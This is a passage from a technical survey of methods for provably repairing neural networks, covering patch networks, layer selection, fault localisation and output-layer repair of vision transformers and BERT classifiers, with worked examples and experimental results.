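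For example, suppose the two-unit network's output may change by at most 0.1 for inputs above 1. With v₁ fixed, b may change by at most 0.1, while v₂ can take any value. The repair v₂ = 0.3 is inside this safe region, but b = v₂ = 0.15 is outside it, even though its largest weight change is half the size. Moving an update into the safe region can also undo the repair, as when reducing b from 0.3 to 0.1 breaks the original rule again. A repair therefore has to satisfy both the original rule and the limit on output changes.

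In their experiments, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use accuracy on an earlier task as the requirement. They estimate this accuracy from a sample and account for the sampling error, so the guarantee holds with a stated probability. The guarantee covers only average accuracy, so the network's outputs for individual inputs can still change.

### Adding a patch for one region

The methods above change the network's weights and then try to limit the effect on other behaviour. Fu and Li's tool, REASSURE, leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a patch network that acts almost entirely within one linear region. The repaired network computes f(x) + h(x), where f is the original network and h is the patch.

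To build the patch, REASSURE first finds a correction p(x) = cx + d. The original network f is affine on the linear region, so f + p is too, and a linear program can find a correction that makes f + p satisfy the predicate throughout the region. The program minimizes the correction's largest value on the region. It can enforce the predicate at the region's corners, or use duality, as ProF does, to avoid listing them.

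The correction would affect every input if REASSURE added it directly. A support network g therefore marks where it should apply. Linear inequalities of the form aᵢx ≤ bᵢ describe the region, and z = bᵢ − aᵢx is the amount by which an input satisfies one of them. For each inequality the support network computes

ReLU(γz + 1) − ReLU(γz),

which is 1 if the inequality holds and falls to 0 once the input violates it by 1/γ. The constant γ sets how quickly this happens. The support network adds up these values, subtracts the number of inequalities minus one, and applies a final ReLU. The result is 1 inside the region and 0 a short distance outside. The patch is then

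h(x) = ReLU(p(x) − K(1 − g(x))) − ReLU(−p(x) − K(1 − g(x))),

where K is at least as large as |p(x)| for any possible input. Inside the region g is 1, so h equals p. As g falls, the formula shrinks the correction towards zero, and h is zero once g is.

The same construction works on part of a linear region, such as the interval from 0 to 0.2 in the two-unit network. A constant correction of 0.3 is one of the smallest possible there. With K = 0.3 and γ = 10, the repaired network returns x + 0.3 on the interval, and the patch has no effect below −0.1 or above 0.3. Unlike the three weight repairs, the patch therefore leaves the outputs at −1 and 1.5 unchanged.

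The repaired function is continuous, but it can be very steep. With γ = 10, the output falls from 0.5 to 0.3 as x rises from 0.2 to 0.3. With γ = 1,000, it falls from 0.5 to 0.201 as x rises from 0.2 to 0.201. A larger γ makes the repair more local, but a controller's output would then change almost as abruptly as if the function were discontinuous.

### What the theorems guarantee

Fu and Li prove that REASSURE is sound and complete. Its linear program always has a solution, because the correction can cancel the slope of f and set the output to a constant that the predicate permits. Single-layer repair does not have this guarantee.

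Fu and Li also prove that if γ is large enough, the patch does not change any linear region that does not touch the repaired one, and does not make a correct neighbouring region faulty. They leave the question of how large γ must be to future work.

The claim about neighbouring regions can also fail when a predicate links several outputs, because each output's correction shrinks separately. Suppose the rule is y₁ ≤ 2y₂ and both outputs are 0 at the edge of a correct neighbouring region. A patch that adds 0.4 to y₁ and 0.2 to y₂ satisfies the rule. With K = 0.4, the corrections shrink to 0.2 and 0 where g = 0.5, which breaks the rule however large γ is.

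The minimality theorem states that, for large enough γ, no other network that satisfies the predicate and is affine on the region has a smaller maximum change in output. The theorem does not limit how many inputs the repair affects. On inputs from 0 to 2, the three weight repairs in the table have the same maximum change as the patch, 0.3, even though b = 0.3 shifts every output by that amount. REASSURE's locality comes from the support network.

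### How REASSURE performs and what it costs

On a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 256 units, Fu and Li repaired up to 100 misclassified images. They measured how far the network's outputs moved, on a scale where the largest possible change is 1. The figures for 100 images are:

| Method | Average change on training and test images | Average change near the repaired images | Accuracy on test images (98.0% before) |
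|---|---|---|---|
| REASSURE | 0.0011 | 0.25 | 99.0% |
| Retraining | 0.0084 | 0.85 | 99.0% |
| Decoupled repair, first hidden layer | 0.0916 | 0.51 | 96.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.2383 | 0.80 | 81.9% |

The 100 images that REASSURE repaired came from the 10,000-image test set, and correcting them accounts for the whole rise in its accuracy. The same is true of the runs with 10, 20 and 50 images, so the rise does not show that the repair generalized. Patches that do not affect other inputs also leave other faulty images uncorrected, unless those images fall in the same linear region as a repaired image.

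Fu and Li also repeated Goldberger and colleagues' watermark experiment. REASSURE removed all 100 watermarks and left accuracy at 96.8%, whereas changing the output layer had reduced accuracy to about 5%. Near the watermarks, however, REASSURE changed the outputs by 0.46 on average. When Fu and Li removed a single watermark, REASSURE changed nearby outputs slightly more than the output-layer repair did (0.090 compared with 0.071).

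In the collision-avoidance test with 87 faulty regions, REASSURE changed outputs on the training data by only 0.0004 on average, and all 79 correct regions in the mirror-image situation stayed correct. But within the area covered by the rule, the average change was 0.459, almost the same as the 0.466 for decoupled repair. Some change there is unavoidable because the network has to give different advice.

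The main drawback is the extra units. The patch for the two-unit network adds seven: two for each of the two inequalities, one for the support network's final ReLU and two for the output. In the collision-avoidance test, each patch added an average of 66 weights and biases after Fu and Li removed redundant inequalities. Patching 87 regions therefore adds about 5,700, nearly twice the roughly 3,000 in the original network. A decoupled network, even with a full second copy of the original, is smaller than the patched network once there are more than about 45 regions.

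For large networks, REASSURE can build the patch from a hidden layer instead of the input. Fu and Li did this for a version of the image classifier AlexNet with about 60 million parameters. The patches added 500,000 parameters on average, about 0.1% of what patches starting at the input would have needed. After 50 repairs, accuracy fell from 83.1% to 81.3%, compared with 68.9% for decoupled repair of the last layer. Such a patch is local only among the hidden layer's values, so it can affect very different images that produce similar values there. Majd and colleagues consider patching promising but doubt that it will scale to high-dimensional inputs, because it has to work with linear regions.

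### Side effects of sixteen methods

Fu and Li tested their own method, REASSURE, so an independent comparison is useful. You et al. ran it and 15 other methods on five image classifiers, and grouped the methods by whether they change the whole model, particular layers, or individual neurons.

| Group | Errors corrected | Test inputs newly misclassified | Relative change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
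| Whole-model methods | 14.82% | 1.94% | +0.17% |
| Layer-level methods | 5.99% | 0.94% | −0.50% |
| Neuron-level methods | 7.32% | 1.72% | −1.01% |

The layer-level methods broke the fewest inputs but also corrected the fewest. Among individual methods in the study, larger changes to the model also tended to correct more errors and introduce more new ones. One method that retrains the model corrected 36.49% of errors and broke 12.39% of inputs, while another that mutates individual weights broke no inputs but corrected almost no errors.

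The two layer-level methods were REASSURE and 3M-DNN, and neither worked on all five classifiers. You et al. set 3M-DNN to repair only one part of each network to save computation. On CIFAR-10, it broke no test inputs and accuracy stayed the same, so it cannot have corrected any. On a face classifier, it broke 3.24% of inputs, and a measure of the difference in error rates between racial groups rose from about 0.020 to 0.029, the largest relative increase in the study.

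REASSURE caused the digit classifier to newly misclassify seven of 5,000 test images (0.14%). The success rate of adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an image to cause an error, rose by about 10% in relative terms, to 89.2%. In work by You and colleagues, REASSURE could be applied only to networks with at least three consecutive fully connected layers. This suggests that they built the patches from a hidden layer, where REASSURE no longer guarantees that changes stay local in the input space.

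Only 11 of 63 combinations of method and classifier corrected more than 5% of errors without reducing accuracy, and ten of these used whole-model methods. You et al. found that combining the original and repaired models, for example by averaging their confidence scores, reduced side effects. But averaging can void the guarantee of a formal repair. Suppose a controller must keep an ankle angle at or below 24 degrees. If the original model sets 26 degrees and the repaired one sets 24, their average of 25 exceeds the limit.

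### Proving that an edit preserves a behaviour

*Certified Mechanistic Edits* (Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha, 2026) edits a network to remove one skill and preserve another, then uses a verifier to prove both results for every input in continuous regions, which measurements on test data cannot do. A skill here is a simple rule with a computable answer, such as whether a sequence contains more of one symbol than another.

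The network has a separate output for each skill. A skill is removed if its output is never positive on a region where it used to be positive, and preserved if its output keeps the correct sign on the regions that define it. Because the edited weights are fixed, checking either condition is an ordinary verification problem. For small networks, Uddin and colleagues use Z3, which gives exact answers. For a standard transformer, the type of network behind language models, they use a tool that computes sound but approximate bounds.

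They also calculate a certified radius, which is how far the region can expand in every direction before the proof fails. Comparing the preserved skill's radius before and after the edit shows how much the edit weakened it:

| Network | Size | Radius before the edit | Radius after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small ReLU network | 2 inputs, 16 hidden units | 0.0996 | 0.0996 |
| Deeper ReLU network | 3 inputs, hidden layers of 12 and 8 units | 0.0938 | 0.0742 |
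| Simplified transformer | 8 values per token, 2 attention heads | 0.0344 | 0.0125 |
| Standard transformer | 64 values per token, 4 attention heads, 2 layers | not reported | 0.0079 and 0.0098 |

The standard transformer has two radii because the preserved skill has two regions, one for each answer. Attacks first found counterexamples at radii of 0.05 and 0.1, so the true radii lie between the proved values and the values where attacks succeeded.

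In the small ReLU network, the edit switched off units that did not feed the preserved skill's output, so that output could not change for any input. The researchers also tested steering, which adds a constant vector to the hidden layer. As long as no unit switches on or off, steering shifts the preserved output in proportion to the vector's size. The certified radius fell from 0.0996 to 0.0656 at a strength of 16, and higher strengths destroyed the preserved skill.

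Uddin and colleagues also prove that no finite set of deterministic tests that only observe outputs can certify that a skill is gone. Their proof uses three ReLU units to create a narrow peak between the test points. In one constructed example, tests on a grid of 40,401 points found no trace of the removed skill, but the solver found an input where it survived. The same happened without deliberate construction in three of 160 trained networks with four or five inputs. Tests could also miss a narrow dip where a preserved skill fails, so zero drawdown on test data does not prove that nothing else has changed.

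The proofs cover only skills that someone has specified, and they become difficult even for very small transformers. With 12 values per token instead of 8, the exact solver exceeded its 300-second limit when the inputs could vary continuously. The approximate method handles larger networks, but its certified regions are small. In the standard transformer, replacing a single token moves the input about 324 times the certified radius, so a proof for one sequence does not extend to a sequence with a different token.

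## Which layer to repair

Most single-layer methods leave the choice of layer to the user, and a poor choice can make the repair impossible or greatly reduce the network's accuracy. In Sotoudeh and Thakur's largest SqueezeNet repair, repairing the worst layer reduced accuracy about eleven times as much as repairing the best.

The frozen layers before and after a layer limit what repairing it can achieve. If the earlier layers map two network inputs to the same values, the repaired layer cannot treat those inputs differently. The later layers may not produce the required output for any values they receive. Only the first limit applies to the output layer, and only the second applies to the first hidden layer. Both apply to the layers in between.

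### What the output layer can fix

For the output layer, the first limit means that two inputs with the same features (values from the last hidden layer) get the same output. If one input's features are the average of two other inputs' features, its output is also the average of their outputs.

For a single output, this gives an exact test of whether the output layer can be repaired. Suppose the output has a lower limit at each input in one group and an upper limit at each input in another. By linear programming duality, the output layer has no repair exactly when some weighted average of the first group's features equals a weighted average of the second group's, and the same weights make the average lower limit greater than the average upper limit. For example, no output-layer repair could make the two-unit network's output high at 0.2 and 0.6 but low at 0.4, because the features at the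 first two inputs, (0.2, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.4), average to (0.4, 0.6), the features at the third. LP solvers can return these weights when a problem is infeasible, so a developer can see which inputs conflict.

Conflicts become more likely as the list of inputs grows. The prosthesis network has 32 features and one output, so its output layer has 32 weights and one bias. Those 33 parameters can usually produce any outputs the user wants for up to 33 samples. With 150 samples, the outputs at some samples determine the outputs at the others.

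The number of inputs does not matter, however, if a single output satisfies the predicate for every input. The solver can then set every output weight to zero and use the biases to return that output. A fixed bound on the ankle angle therefore always has an output-layer repair, although this repair would stop the ankle from moving.

A classifier has a similar solution when the permitted answers are the same throughout the region. ACAS Xu chooses the advisory with the lowest score, and property 8 permits clear-of-conflict and "weak left". Lowering the biases of those two scores by the same large amount makes one of them the lowest at every input in the region. It does not change which of the two is lower, so it also satisfies the stronger condition that Sotoudeh and Thakur imposed. An output-layer repair therefore had to exist for their slices, and one also exists for the whole five-dimensional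 box. But a large shift would make the network give those two advisories outside the region too, where they may be dangerous, so a feasible repair is not necessarily a good one.

### Why two studies found opposite results

In the prosthesis study, Majd and colleagues tried repairing the output layer and the last hidden layer, and found no feasible output-layer repair for the rate limit or the if-then rule. In their 2021 experiments, they had also found some output-layer repairs infeasible, but no hidden-layer repairs. On the ACAS Xu slices, by contrast, Sotoudeh and Thakur found that only the output layer had a repair.

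The predicates explain part of the difference. Under the rate limit, the permitted ankle angles differ from sample to sample, so no constant output can satisfy it. But the network receives the previous angle as an input, and any weighted sum of the 32 features that matched this angle to within 2 degrees at every sample would have been a valid repair. The infeasible result suggests that the frozen layers had not preserved the previous angle in a form the output layer could recover. Repairing a hidden layer can change the features.

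The result for the if-then rule is harder to explain. The rule allows any ankle angle of at most 1 degree, so an output layer that always returned 0 would be a feasible repair, though a useless controller. The program must therefore have contained some further restriction, most likely the cap on how far each weight may change. No output-layer repair existed within that restriction, but a looser cap might have allowed one.

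For ACAS Xu, the output-layer repair exists because the output biases can shift a score by the same amount for every input. A hidden layer can't do this directly, because its changes reach the scores only through later units that are on, and different units are on in different linear regions. One set of weight changes had to work for more than 150,000 key points. Five of the hidden layers have 2,550 weights and biases each, ten times as many as the output layer, but the extra weights were not enough.

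The type of network also matters. The failures on ACAS Xu rule out only decoupled repairs, whereas the mixed-integer program of Majd and colleagues can switch units on and off. Sotoudeh and Thakur also fine-tuned single layers of the ordinary network. Fine-tuning either of the last two layers corrected all the unseen violations, though not all the repair points. Fine-tuning any earlier layer corrected fewer than 10% of the unseen violations. The last hidden layer may therefore have been close to repairable, while the earlier ones look difficult for either method.

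### How the choice affects accuracy

The SqueezeNet experiments are the most complete comparison of layers. Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired each of ten layers on four sets of photographs, with these results:

| Photographs | Layers repaired | Drawdown, best layer | Drawdown, worst layer | Drawdown, fastest layer | Time, best layer | Time, fastest layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 of 10 | 3.6 | 39.0 | 39.0 | 1.7 min | 0.8 min |
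| 200 | 10 of 10 | 1.1 | 40.8 | 31.4 | 2.8 min | 1.4 min |
| 400 | 10 of 10 | 5.1 | 51.4 | 45.0 | 4.8 min | 3.0 min |
| 752 | 7 of 10 | 5.3 | 58.8 | 58.8 | 8.5 min | 6.1 min |

With 752 photographs, repair failed on three layers. One timed out, and the other two provably had no decoupled repair. Both had been repairable with 400 photographs, so the additional photographs created conflicts. Unlike on ACAS Xu, no single answer could satisfy all the constraints, because the photographs belong to nine classes.

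In all four experiments, stopping at the first repair to finish would have lost at least 31 points of accuracy. The fastest layer to repair was the worst choice in two of them, and the best layer took only a few minutes longer.

Later layers generally lost less accuracy, and Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest concentrating on them when repairing similar image classifiers. This need not mean the very last layer. In their digit classifier, which has three layers, repairing the second consistently did less damage than repairing the third:

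| Fog lines | Drawdown, layer 2 | Drawdown, layer 3 | Generalization, layer 2 | Generalization, layer 3 | Time, layer 2 | Time, layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 | 5.7 | 30.7 | 32.1 | 115 s | 1.7 s |
| 25 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 35.5 | 38.3 | 167 s | 3.7 s |
| 50 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 38.3 | 44.5 | 269 s | 8.0 s |
| 100 | 2.4 | 5.9 | 42.9 | 46.0 | 656 s | 18.4 s |

Layer 3 generalized slightly better and was far quicker to repair. With 100 lines, it gained 3.1 points more than layer 2 on foggy digits but lost 3.5 points more on clean ones. Repairing layer 3 would give better overall accuracy only if more than about 53% of the images were foggy.

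The better layer to repair can also depend on the repair method. When Sotoudeh and Thakur fine-tuned a single layer of the digit classifier and stopped early, tuning layer 2 raised accuracy on foggy digits by 12 to 18 points, while tuning layer 3 raised it by less than 4. With the linear program, repairing layer 3 generalized better than repairing layer 2. A quick trial with gradient descent is therefore an unreliable way to choose which layer to repair with a linear program.

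### Two networks where hidden layers did better

The 2021 experiments of Majd and colleagues also favour hidden layers. One small network, with two hidden layers of three units, rotated a square of points by 45 degrees about its centre. The repair had to keep all the outputs inside a slightly smaller diamond. The other was the robot-arm network. The largest weight changes were:

| Network | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Third hidden layer | Output layer |
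|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.391 | 0.441 | no such layer | 0.761 |
| Robot arm | not reported | not reported | 0.576 | 0.802 |

In both networks, repairing a hidden layer also gave a lower prediction error than repairing the output layer. In the rotation network, the error was only slightly lower for the first hidden layer than for the second. Majd and colleagues therefore suggest that any hidden layer would do, which favours the later ones because their repairs are faster to compute.

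The output layer may have done worse because of the geometry of the rotation task. Rotating the square produces a diamond, and the permitted diamond is five-sixths as wide. If the hidden units stay on across the whole square, the features are affine in the input, so the output layer can only apply one affine map to every point. The simplest one that works shrinks the whole diamond, including points that were already within bounds. Changing a hidden layer can add a bend to the map, which pushes in the corners and leaves most of the middle unchanged.

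These results come from two small networks, and the method minimises the training loss as well as the largest weight change. Sotoudeh and Thakur's linear program minimises only the weight change, so its objective doesn't protect accuracy when a change to an early layer affects the rest of the network. This difference may explain why repairing early layers worked badly in SqueezeNet but well in the rotation network, although the networks also differ in size and type. ProRepair's success with early layers also suggests that they are not always a bad choice.

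### Repairing part of a layer

A repair can also change the weights of only some of a layer's units. This makes a mixed-integer program smaller, because the frozen units have constant outputs at each sample and need no binary variables. Freeing 10 of the 64 units in the last hidden layer cuts the binary variables from 64 to at most 10 per sample. The reduction is smaller in an earlier layer, because every unit in the later layers may still switch between active and inactive.

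Majd and colleagues repaired a prosthesis controller with 64 units per hidden layer. Repairing a full layer took six hours and reached an objective value of 40.29, where lower is better. Repairing only ten selected units took 30 minutes and reached 42.99, about 7% higher.

The time saved is smaller if the time needed to choose the ten units is included. Majd and colleagues appear to have found these units by first solving the full-layer problem with an added penalty on the sum of the weight changes. This penalty drives many changes to exactly zero, which shows which units the repair can do without. A developer who has already solved the full problem has little need for a faster version, unless the same units can be reused for later repairs.

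Majd and colleagues also made 35 random selections of ten units each, and some had no feasible repair. A failed partial repair therefore rules out only that selection of units. When a partial repair succeeds, it has the same guarantee as a full-layer repair.

Limited memory can also make a partial repair necessary, as it did for APRNN and decoupled repair in the backdoor tests, so the choice of which units to repair can matter even when speed is not a concern.

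### Finding the units responsible for a fault

Several methods try to locate the faulty units before changing any weights. In their comparison of repair methods, You and colleagues describe the main approaches. Arachne and I-REPAIR use gradients to find weights that affect faulty inputs more than correct ones. NeuRecover looks for an earlier point in training at which the network answered a faulty input correctly, and compares the weights from that point with the current ones. CARE estimates each unit's causal effect, meaning how much the faulty behaviour would change if the unit's output were set to a different value. It then adjusts the units with the largest effects using particle swarm optimization, in which many candidate solutions move towards the best ones found so far.

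NNrepair searches for suspicious weights and uses constraint solving to repair either the last layer or an intermediate one. The last layer is simpler to repair because the required class can be written directly as a constraint. Repairing an intermediate layer requires a target for its hidden values, much as ProRepair requires a box of acceptable features.

*Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* presents SHARPEN, which ranks layers first and then the units within them. It uses Shapley values, which divide credit among the players in a cooperative game. Suppose unit A alone raises the score of a wrong answer by 2, unit B alone has no effect, and the two together raise it by 6. A contributes 2 if added first and 6 if added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 4. The same calculation gives B a value of 2. Computing exact values requires considering every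 order, which is impractical for thousands of units, so SHARPEN approximates them with a single backward pass through the network.

To find a backdoor, SHARPEN calculates these values for both the faulty network and a clean copy from before the attack. A layer's score is the average absolute difference between the two networks' values. In one image classifier, the last two fully connected layers scored highest, and the researchers also selected two late convolutional layers. This procedure needs the clean network, and a developer who still had it could use it instead of repairing the faulty one.

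SHARPEN then repairs the chosen units by random search. It generates many candidate weight changes, keeps the best, and concentrates the next round of candidates around them. Because the search does not require linear constraints, it can change units in several layers at once.

The choice of units made a large difference in SHARPEN's tests:

| Fault | Reduction with top-ranked units | Reduction with random units | Reduction with bottom-ranked units |
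|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 99.1% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Adversarial attacks | 95.0% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Racial bias in income prediction | 90.8% | 36.4% | 16.7% |

In the backdoor test, changing 20 units per layer worked best. Changing more made the search harder without improving the repair. But the researchers compared different units and, unlike Sotoudeh and Thakur, did not repair each layer in turn, so their results do not show that the layer with the highest score is the best one to repair.

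Locating faults can also be slow. In the same study, CARE took 43 seconds to locate the faulty units in one image classifier but more than nine hours in a larger one, while SHARPEN took about 12 seconds in the larger one. CARE's repair of the larger classifier also barely reduced the backdoor's success. SHARPEN's developers ran this comparison themselves.

None of these rankings guarantees that the selected units can be repaired, so any guarantee has to come from the repair step. CARE, Arachne and SHARPEN search for better weights, and I-REPAIR uses gradient descent, so none of them guarantees that a predicate holds. NNrepair's solver can enforce its constraints, but only for the inputs those constraints cover. A developer could also select units with one of the rankings and repair them with a mixed-integer or linear program, which would guarantee the predicate at the listed inputs. Majd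 and colleagues propose a similar approach that selects units with methods for pruning unneeded weights.

### Choosing a layer in practice

No rule in this evidence reliably picks the best layer in advance, but trying several layers is often affordable. With 100 photographs, Sotoudeh and Thakur could repair all ten SqueezeNet layers in 4 minutes in parallel or 15 minutes in sequence. Even with all 752, the parallel runs took less than an hour and a half. The following procedure makes use of this:

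1. Set aside two samples of ordinary inputs, one for choosing the layer and one for an unbiased measurement of the final repair.
2. Try the output layer first, since it is usually the cheapest to repair. If the solver proves that no repair exists, check which inputs conflict and whether a cap on the weight changes caused the failure.
3. Run the other layers in parallel on a small part of the repair set. A layer that provably cannot satisfy these constraints cannot satisfy a longer list that includes them, so it can be dropped, provided the other settings stay the same. A layer that succeeds may still fail on the full set.
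4. Repair the remaining layers on the full set with a time limit, starting with those nearest the output if there are too few processors to run them all. A layer that times out may still have a repair.
5. Compare all the successful repairs on the first sample, including how many correct answers each one breaks. Neither the fastest solution nor the smallest weight change is a safe guide.
6. If a hidden layer takes too long, free only some of its units, chosen by a ranking or a sparsity penalty. If that fails, add more units before giving up on the layer.
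7. Measure the chosen repair on the second sample. If the method guarantees only a list of points and the predicate must hold on a region, run a verifier as well.

If every layer provably fails, the remaining options are to change several layers, add a patch network or relax the predicate.

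## Single-layer repair in transformers

Most of the networks in the earlier experiments consist of affine layers and ReLUs. Current language models use transformers, which also multiply together values computed from the input. Methods that check corners to guarantee that the constraints hold throughout a region of inputs therefore don't work for transformers. Repair at a list of individual inputs still works if the repaired layer is close to the output.

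### What attention changes

A transformer turns its input into a sequence of vectors, one for each token (a word or part of a word) or each patch of an image. Its attention layers replace every vector with a weighted average of vectors computed from the whole sequence. Each layer computes the weights from its input by multiplying pairs of vectors to get scores, then applying a function called softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

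For example, suppose two tokens have the values x and 0. The first token's score for itself is x · x = x² and for the other is 0, so attention returns x · e^(x²) / (e^(x²) + 1). This is 0 at x = 0, about 0.73 at x = 1 and about 1.96 at x = 2. The rule that the output must be at least 0.9x holds at 0 and 2 but fails at 1, even though no unit switches on or off in between.

Transformers also tend to use smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs, and they rescale each vector by its own standard deviation. As a result, they don't have linear regions whose corners a repair method could list.

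For a single listed input, the frozen layers before the repair layer produce a fixed vector, whatever operations they contain, so a linear program can still repair the output layer. If the repair layer comes just before the output layer, a single activation function separates the unknown weights from the scores. If the repair layer is further back, the unknown weights pass through attention, which multiplies them by one another.

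### PRoViT: the output layer of a vision transformer

*Provable Repair of Vision Transformers* (Nawas, Tao and Thakur, 2024) presents PRoViT, which repairs a vision transformer by editing only its output layer. A vision transformer splits an image into patches, passes them through a series of encoder layers that contain attention, and summarises the image in one feature vector. The output layer computes a score for each class from this vector.

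The ordinary linear program for this layer treats every output weight as an unknown. The transformer ViT-B/16 has 768 features and 1,000 classes, which gives 769,000 unknown weights and biases, and each image adds 999 inequalities. PRoViT shrinks the program by changing only the weights and biases of the classes that appear in the repair set. Call this set of classes K, and write y for the original scores and ŷ for the new ones. PRoViT minimises the change in the weights and biases, subject to two conditions for each image with correct class l:

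ŷ_l > ŷ_i, for every other class i in K

ŷ_l > the largest of the original scores y.

Classes outside K keep their original scores, so the second condition makes the correct class score higher than all of them. With 14 classes in the repair set, the program has 10,766 unknowns and 14 inequalities per image.

The second condition is stricter than necessary. Suppose an image of class A has scores of 3 for A, 5 for B and 4 for C, and only A and B are in K. Raising A to 4.1 and lowering B to 3.5 would correct the classification, but PRoViT requires A to exceed 5 even if B's score falls. It can therefore make a larger change than it needs to, or fail to find a repair that exists.

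The smaller program took 261 seconds to correct 700 images from 14 classes. The ordinary program took 28,115 seconds and ran out of memory on larger sets. The two gave nearly the same drawdown and generalization.

Nawas and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the output layer until it classified every repair image correctly, and a combination that fine-tunes briefly and then solves the linear program. They tested all three on photographs with added fog, frost, snow or brightness. These are the results for ViT-L/32, which classified 77.0% of ordinary test photographs correctly before the repair:

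| Method | Images repaired | Drawdown (points) | Generalization (points) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear program | 2,000 | 0.01 | 43.8 | 440 s |
| Fine-tuning, output layer | 2,000 | 0.22 | 53.4 | 537 s |
| Both | 2,000 | 0.08 | 49.1 | 541 s |
| Fine-tuning, all layers | 2,000 | 76.8 | 24.7 | 8,502 s |
| Linear program | 10,000 | 0.02 | 31.7 | 3,095 s |
| Fine-tuning, output layer | 10,000 | 3.24 | 36.2 | 3,960 s |
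| Both | 10,000 | 0.74 | 37.8 | 3,576 s |
| Fine-tuning, all layers | 10,000 | – | – | over 20,000 s |

The 10,000 repair images came from only 100 photographs, so they are less varied than 10,000 separate photographs would be. Each class contributed 500 images, which were altered and rotated versions of five photographs. The generalization set used the other 45 photographs of each class, which makes the gains on it more convincing.

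Fine-tuning all the layers left the network with an accuracy of about 0.2% on ordinary photographs. The 2,000 repair images came from four of the 1,000 classes, and the network had probably learned to answer with only those four, which would limit its accuracy to at most 0.4%. Mixing ordinary photographs into the training data might have prevented this, so the comparison shows little about how well careful fine-tuning of the whole network could work.

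The same method reduced accuracy more in convolutional networks. With the same 2,000 images, the linear program lowered accuracy by 11.3 points for ResNet152 and 1.0 point for VGG19, while fine-tuning the output layer lowered it by 77.9 and 56.0 points. Nawas and colleagues conclude that output-layer repair suits vision transformers in particular, and they leave the explanation to future work. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker for the linear program than for fine-tuning, since the linear program lowered VGG19's accuracy by less than two points even with 10,000 images.

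PRoViT is fast only when the repair set contains few classes. With 2,000 foggy images from 400 classes, repairing ViT-L/32 with the linear program took 42 hours and lowered accuracy by 0.12 points, while fine-tuning the output layer took 53 seconds and lowered accuracy by 5.7 points.

### WARP: the layer before the classifier

An output layer with only two classes gives a repair far fewer parameters to adjust. *WARP*, by Hsu, Chen and colleagues, repairs text classifiers built on BERT and DistilBERT, whose output layers turn 768 features into two scores. Only the difference between the scores affects the decision, so the layer has just 769 useful parameters (768 weights and one bias), while the largest repair in the main comparison imposed 908 constraints. WARP therefore freezes the output layer and changes the dense layer before it, which has 768 × 768 weights.

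For a sentence that reaches this layer as the vector v, the network computes the scores

s = W_c σ(Wv + b) + b_c,

where σ is a ReLU in DistilBERT and tanh in BERT, and only W may change. The gap is the correct class's score minus the highest other score, so a positive gap means a correct answer. Because of σ, the gap is not linear in W. WARP replaces it with its tangent at the current weights:

new gap ≈ current gap + a · β,

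where β lists the unknown changes and a records how fast the gap grows with each of them.

The quadratic program then minimises

(ρ/2)‖β‖² + λ Σᵢ ξᵢ

subject to

gapᵢ + aᵢ · β + ξᵢ ≥ 1, for every sentence i to correct

gapⱼ + pⱼ · β ≥ 0.3, for every sentence j to preserve

ξᵢ ≥ 0.

The vector pⱼ has the same role as aᵢ, and the gap of a preserved sentence is measured from the answer the network gave before the program ran. The slack ξᵢ allows a correction to fall short in one round, with a large penalty, while the preservation constraints allow no slack.

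One round may not be enough, because the tangent is accurate only for small changes. Suppose a sentence's gap is 4 tanh(w) − 1 and w starts at 0, so the gap is −1. According to the tangent, w = 0.5 should raise the gap to 1, but it actually raises it to 0.85. A second round brings the gap to 0.997, and a third to 1.000. In the experiments, four to six rounds were enough.

WARP stops when the actual network gives every sentence on the correction list a gap of at least 1. Because this final check uses the actual network, error in the tangent approximation cannot invalidate the guarantee for these sentences. The stopping rule does not check the preserved sentences. In two of the four experiments, 2 and 14 of the 800 preserved sentences, respectively, ended with gaps slightly below 0.3, though the network still classified all of them correctly.

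Before solving the quadratic program, WARP fine-tunes the repair layer and the output layer for up to 30 steps on eight extra examples, and keeps the version in which the allowed changes affect the gap most. The whole procedure therefore changes two layers, although the quadratic program changes only one.

### How well WARP performs

Hsu and colleagues used two tasks: SST-2, classifying a review as positive or negative, and RTE, determining whether one sentence follows from another. The faulty inputs were sentences altered to mislead the classifier, 105 or 108 for SST-2 and 47 or 50 for RTE. They compared WARP with fine-tuning all the layers and with LoRA, which uses gradient descent to learn a small correction to one layer.

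| Task and model | Method | Faulty sentences corrected | Accuracy on ordinary inputs | Accuracy on unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, DistilBERT | WARP | 100% | 91.4% | 69.0% |
| | LoRA, same layer | 75.9% | 97.5% | 56.7% |
| | Fine-tuning, all layers | 100% | 93.6% | 50.2% |
| SST-2, BERT | WARP | 100% | 92.7% | 64.7% |
| | LoRA, same layer | 91.9% | 98.0% | 60.0% |
| | Fine-tuning, all layers | 100% | 93.8% | 56.7% |
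| RTE, DistilBERT | WARP | 100% | 83.8% | 44.1% |
| | LoRA, same layer | 62.7% | 97.0% | 32.3% |
| | Fine-tuning, all layers | 100% | 80.8% | 36.3% |
| RTE, BERT | WARP | 100% | 86.2% | 47.9% |
| | LoRA, same layer | 45.5% | 99.0% | 40.6% |
| | Fine-tuning, all layers | 100% | 87.4% | 40.1% |

WARP generalized best to unseen attacks on both tasks, but on RTE it got fewer than half of them right, which is worse than guessing between two answers. It also made the network misclassify between 7% and 16% of the ordinary inputs that the network had classified correctly just before the quadratic program ran. For SST-2 these inputs were Yelp reviews, so the figures don't measure the effect on SST-2's own sentences.

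Accuracy on ordinary inputs depends heavily on the preservation list. For DistilBERT on SST-2, it was 95.8% with 2,400 preserved sentences, 52.9% with 50 and 0.8% with none. Because the task has only two classes, 0.8% accuracy means that the repaired network had reversed almost all its answers. Reversing them corrects every sentence on the correction list, since the original network had misclassified them all. PRoViT needs no preservation list to keep its drawdown low, probably because it changes the scores of only a few classes out of 1,000.

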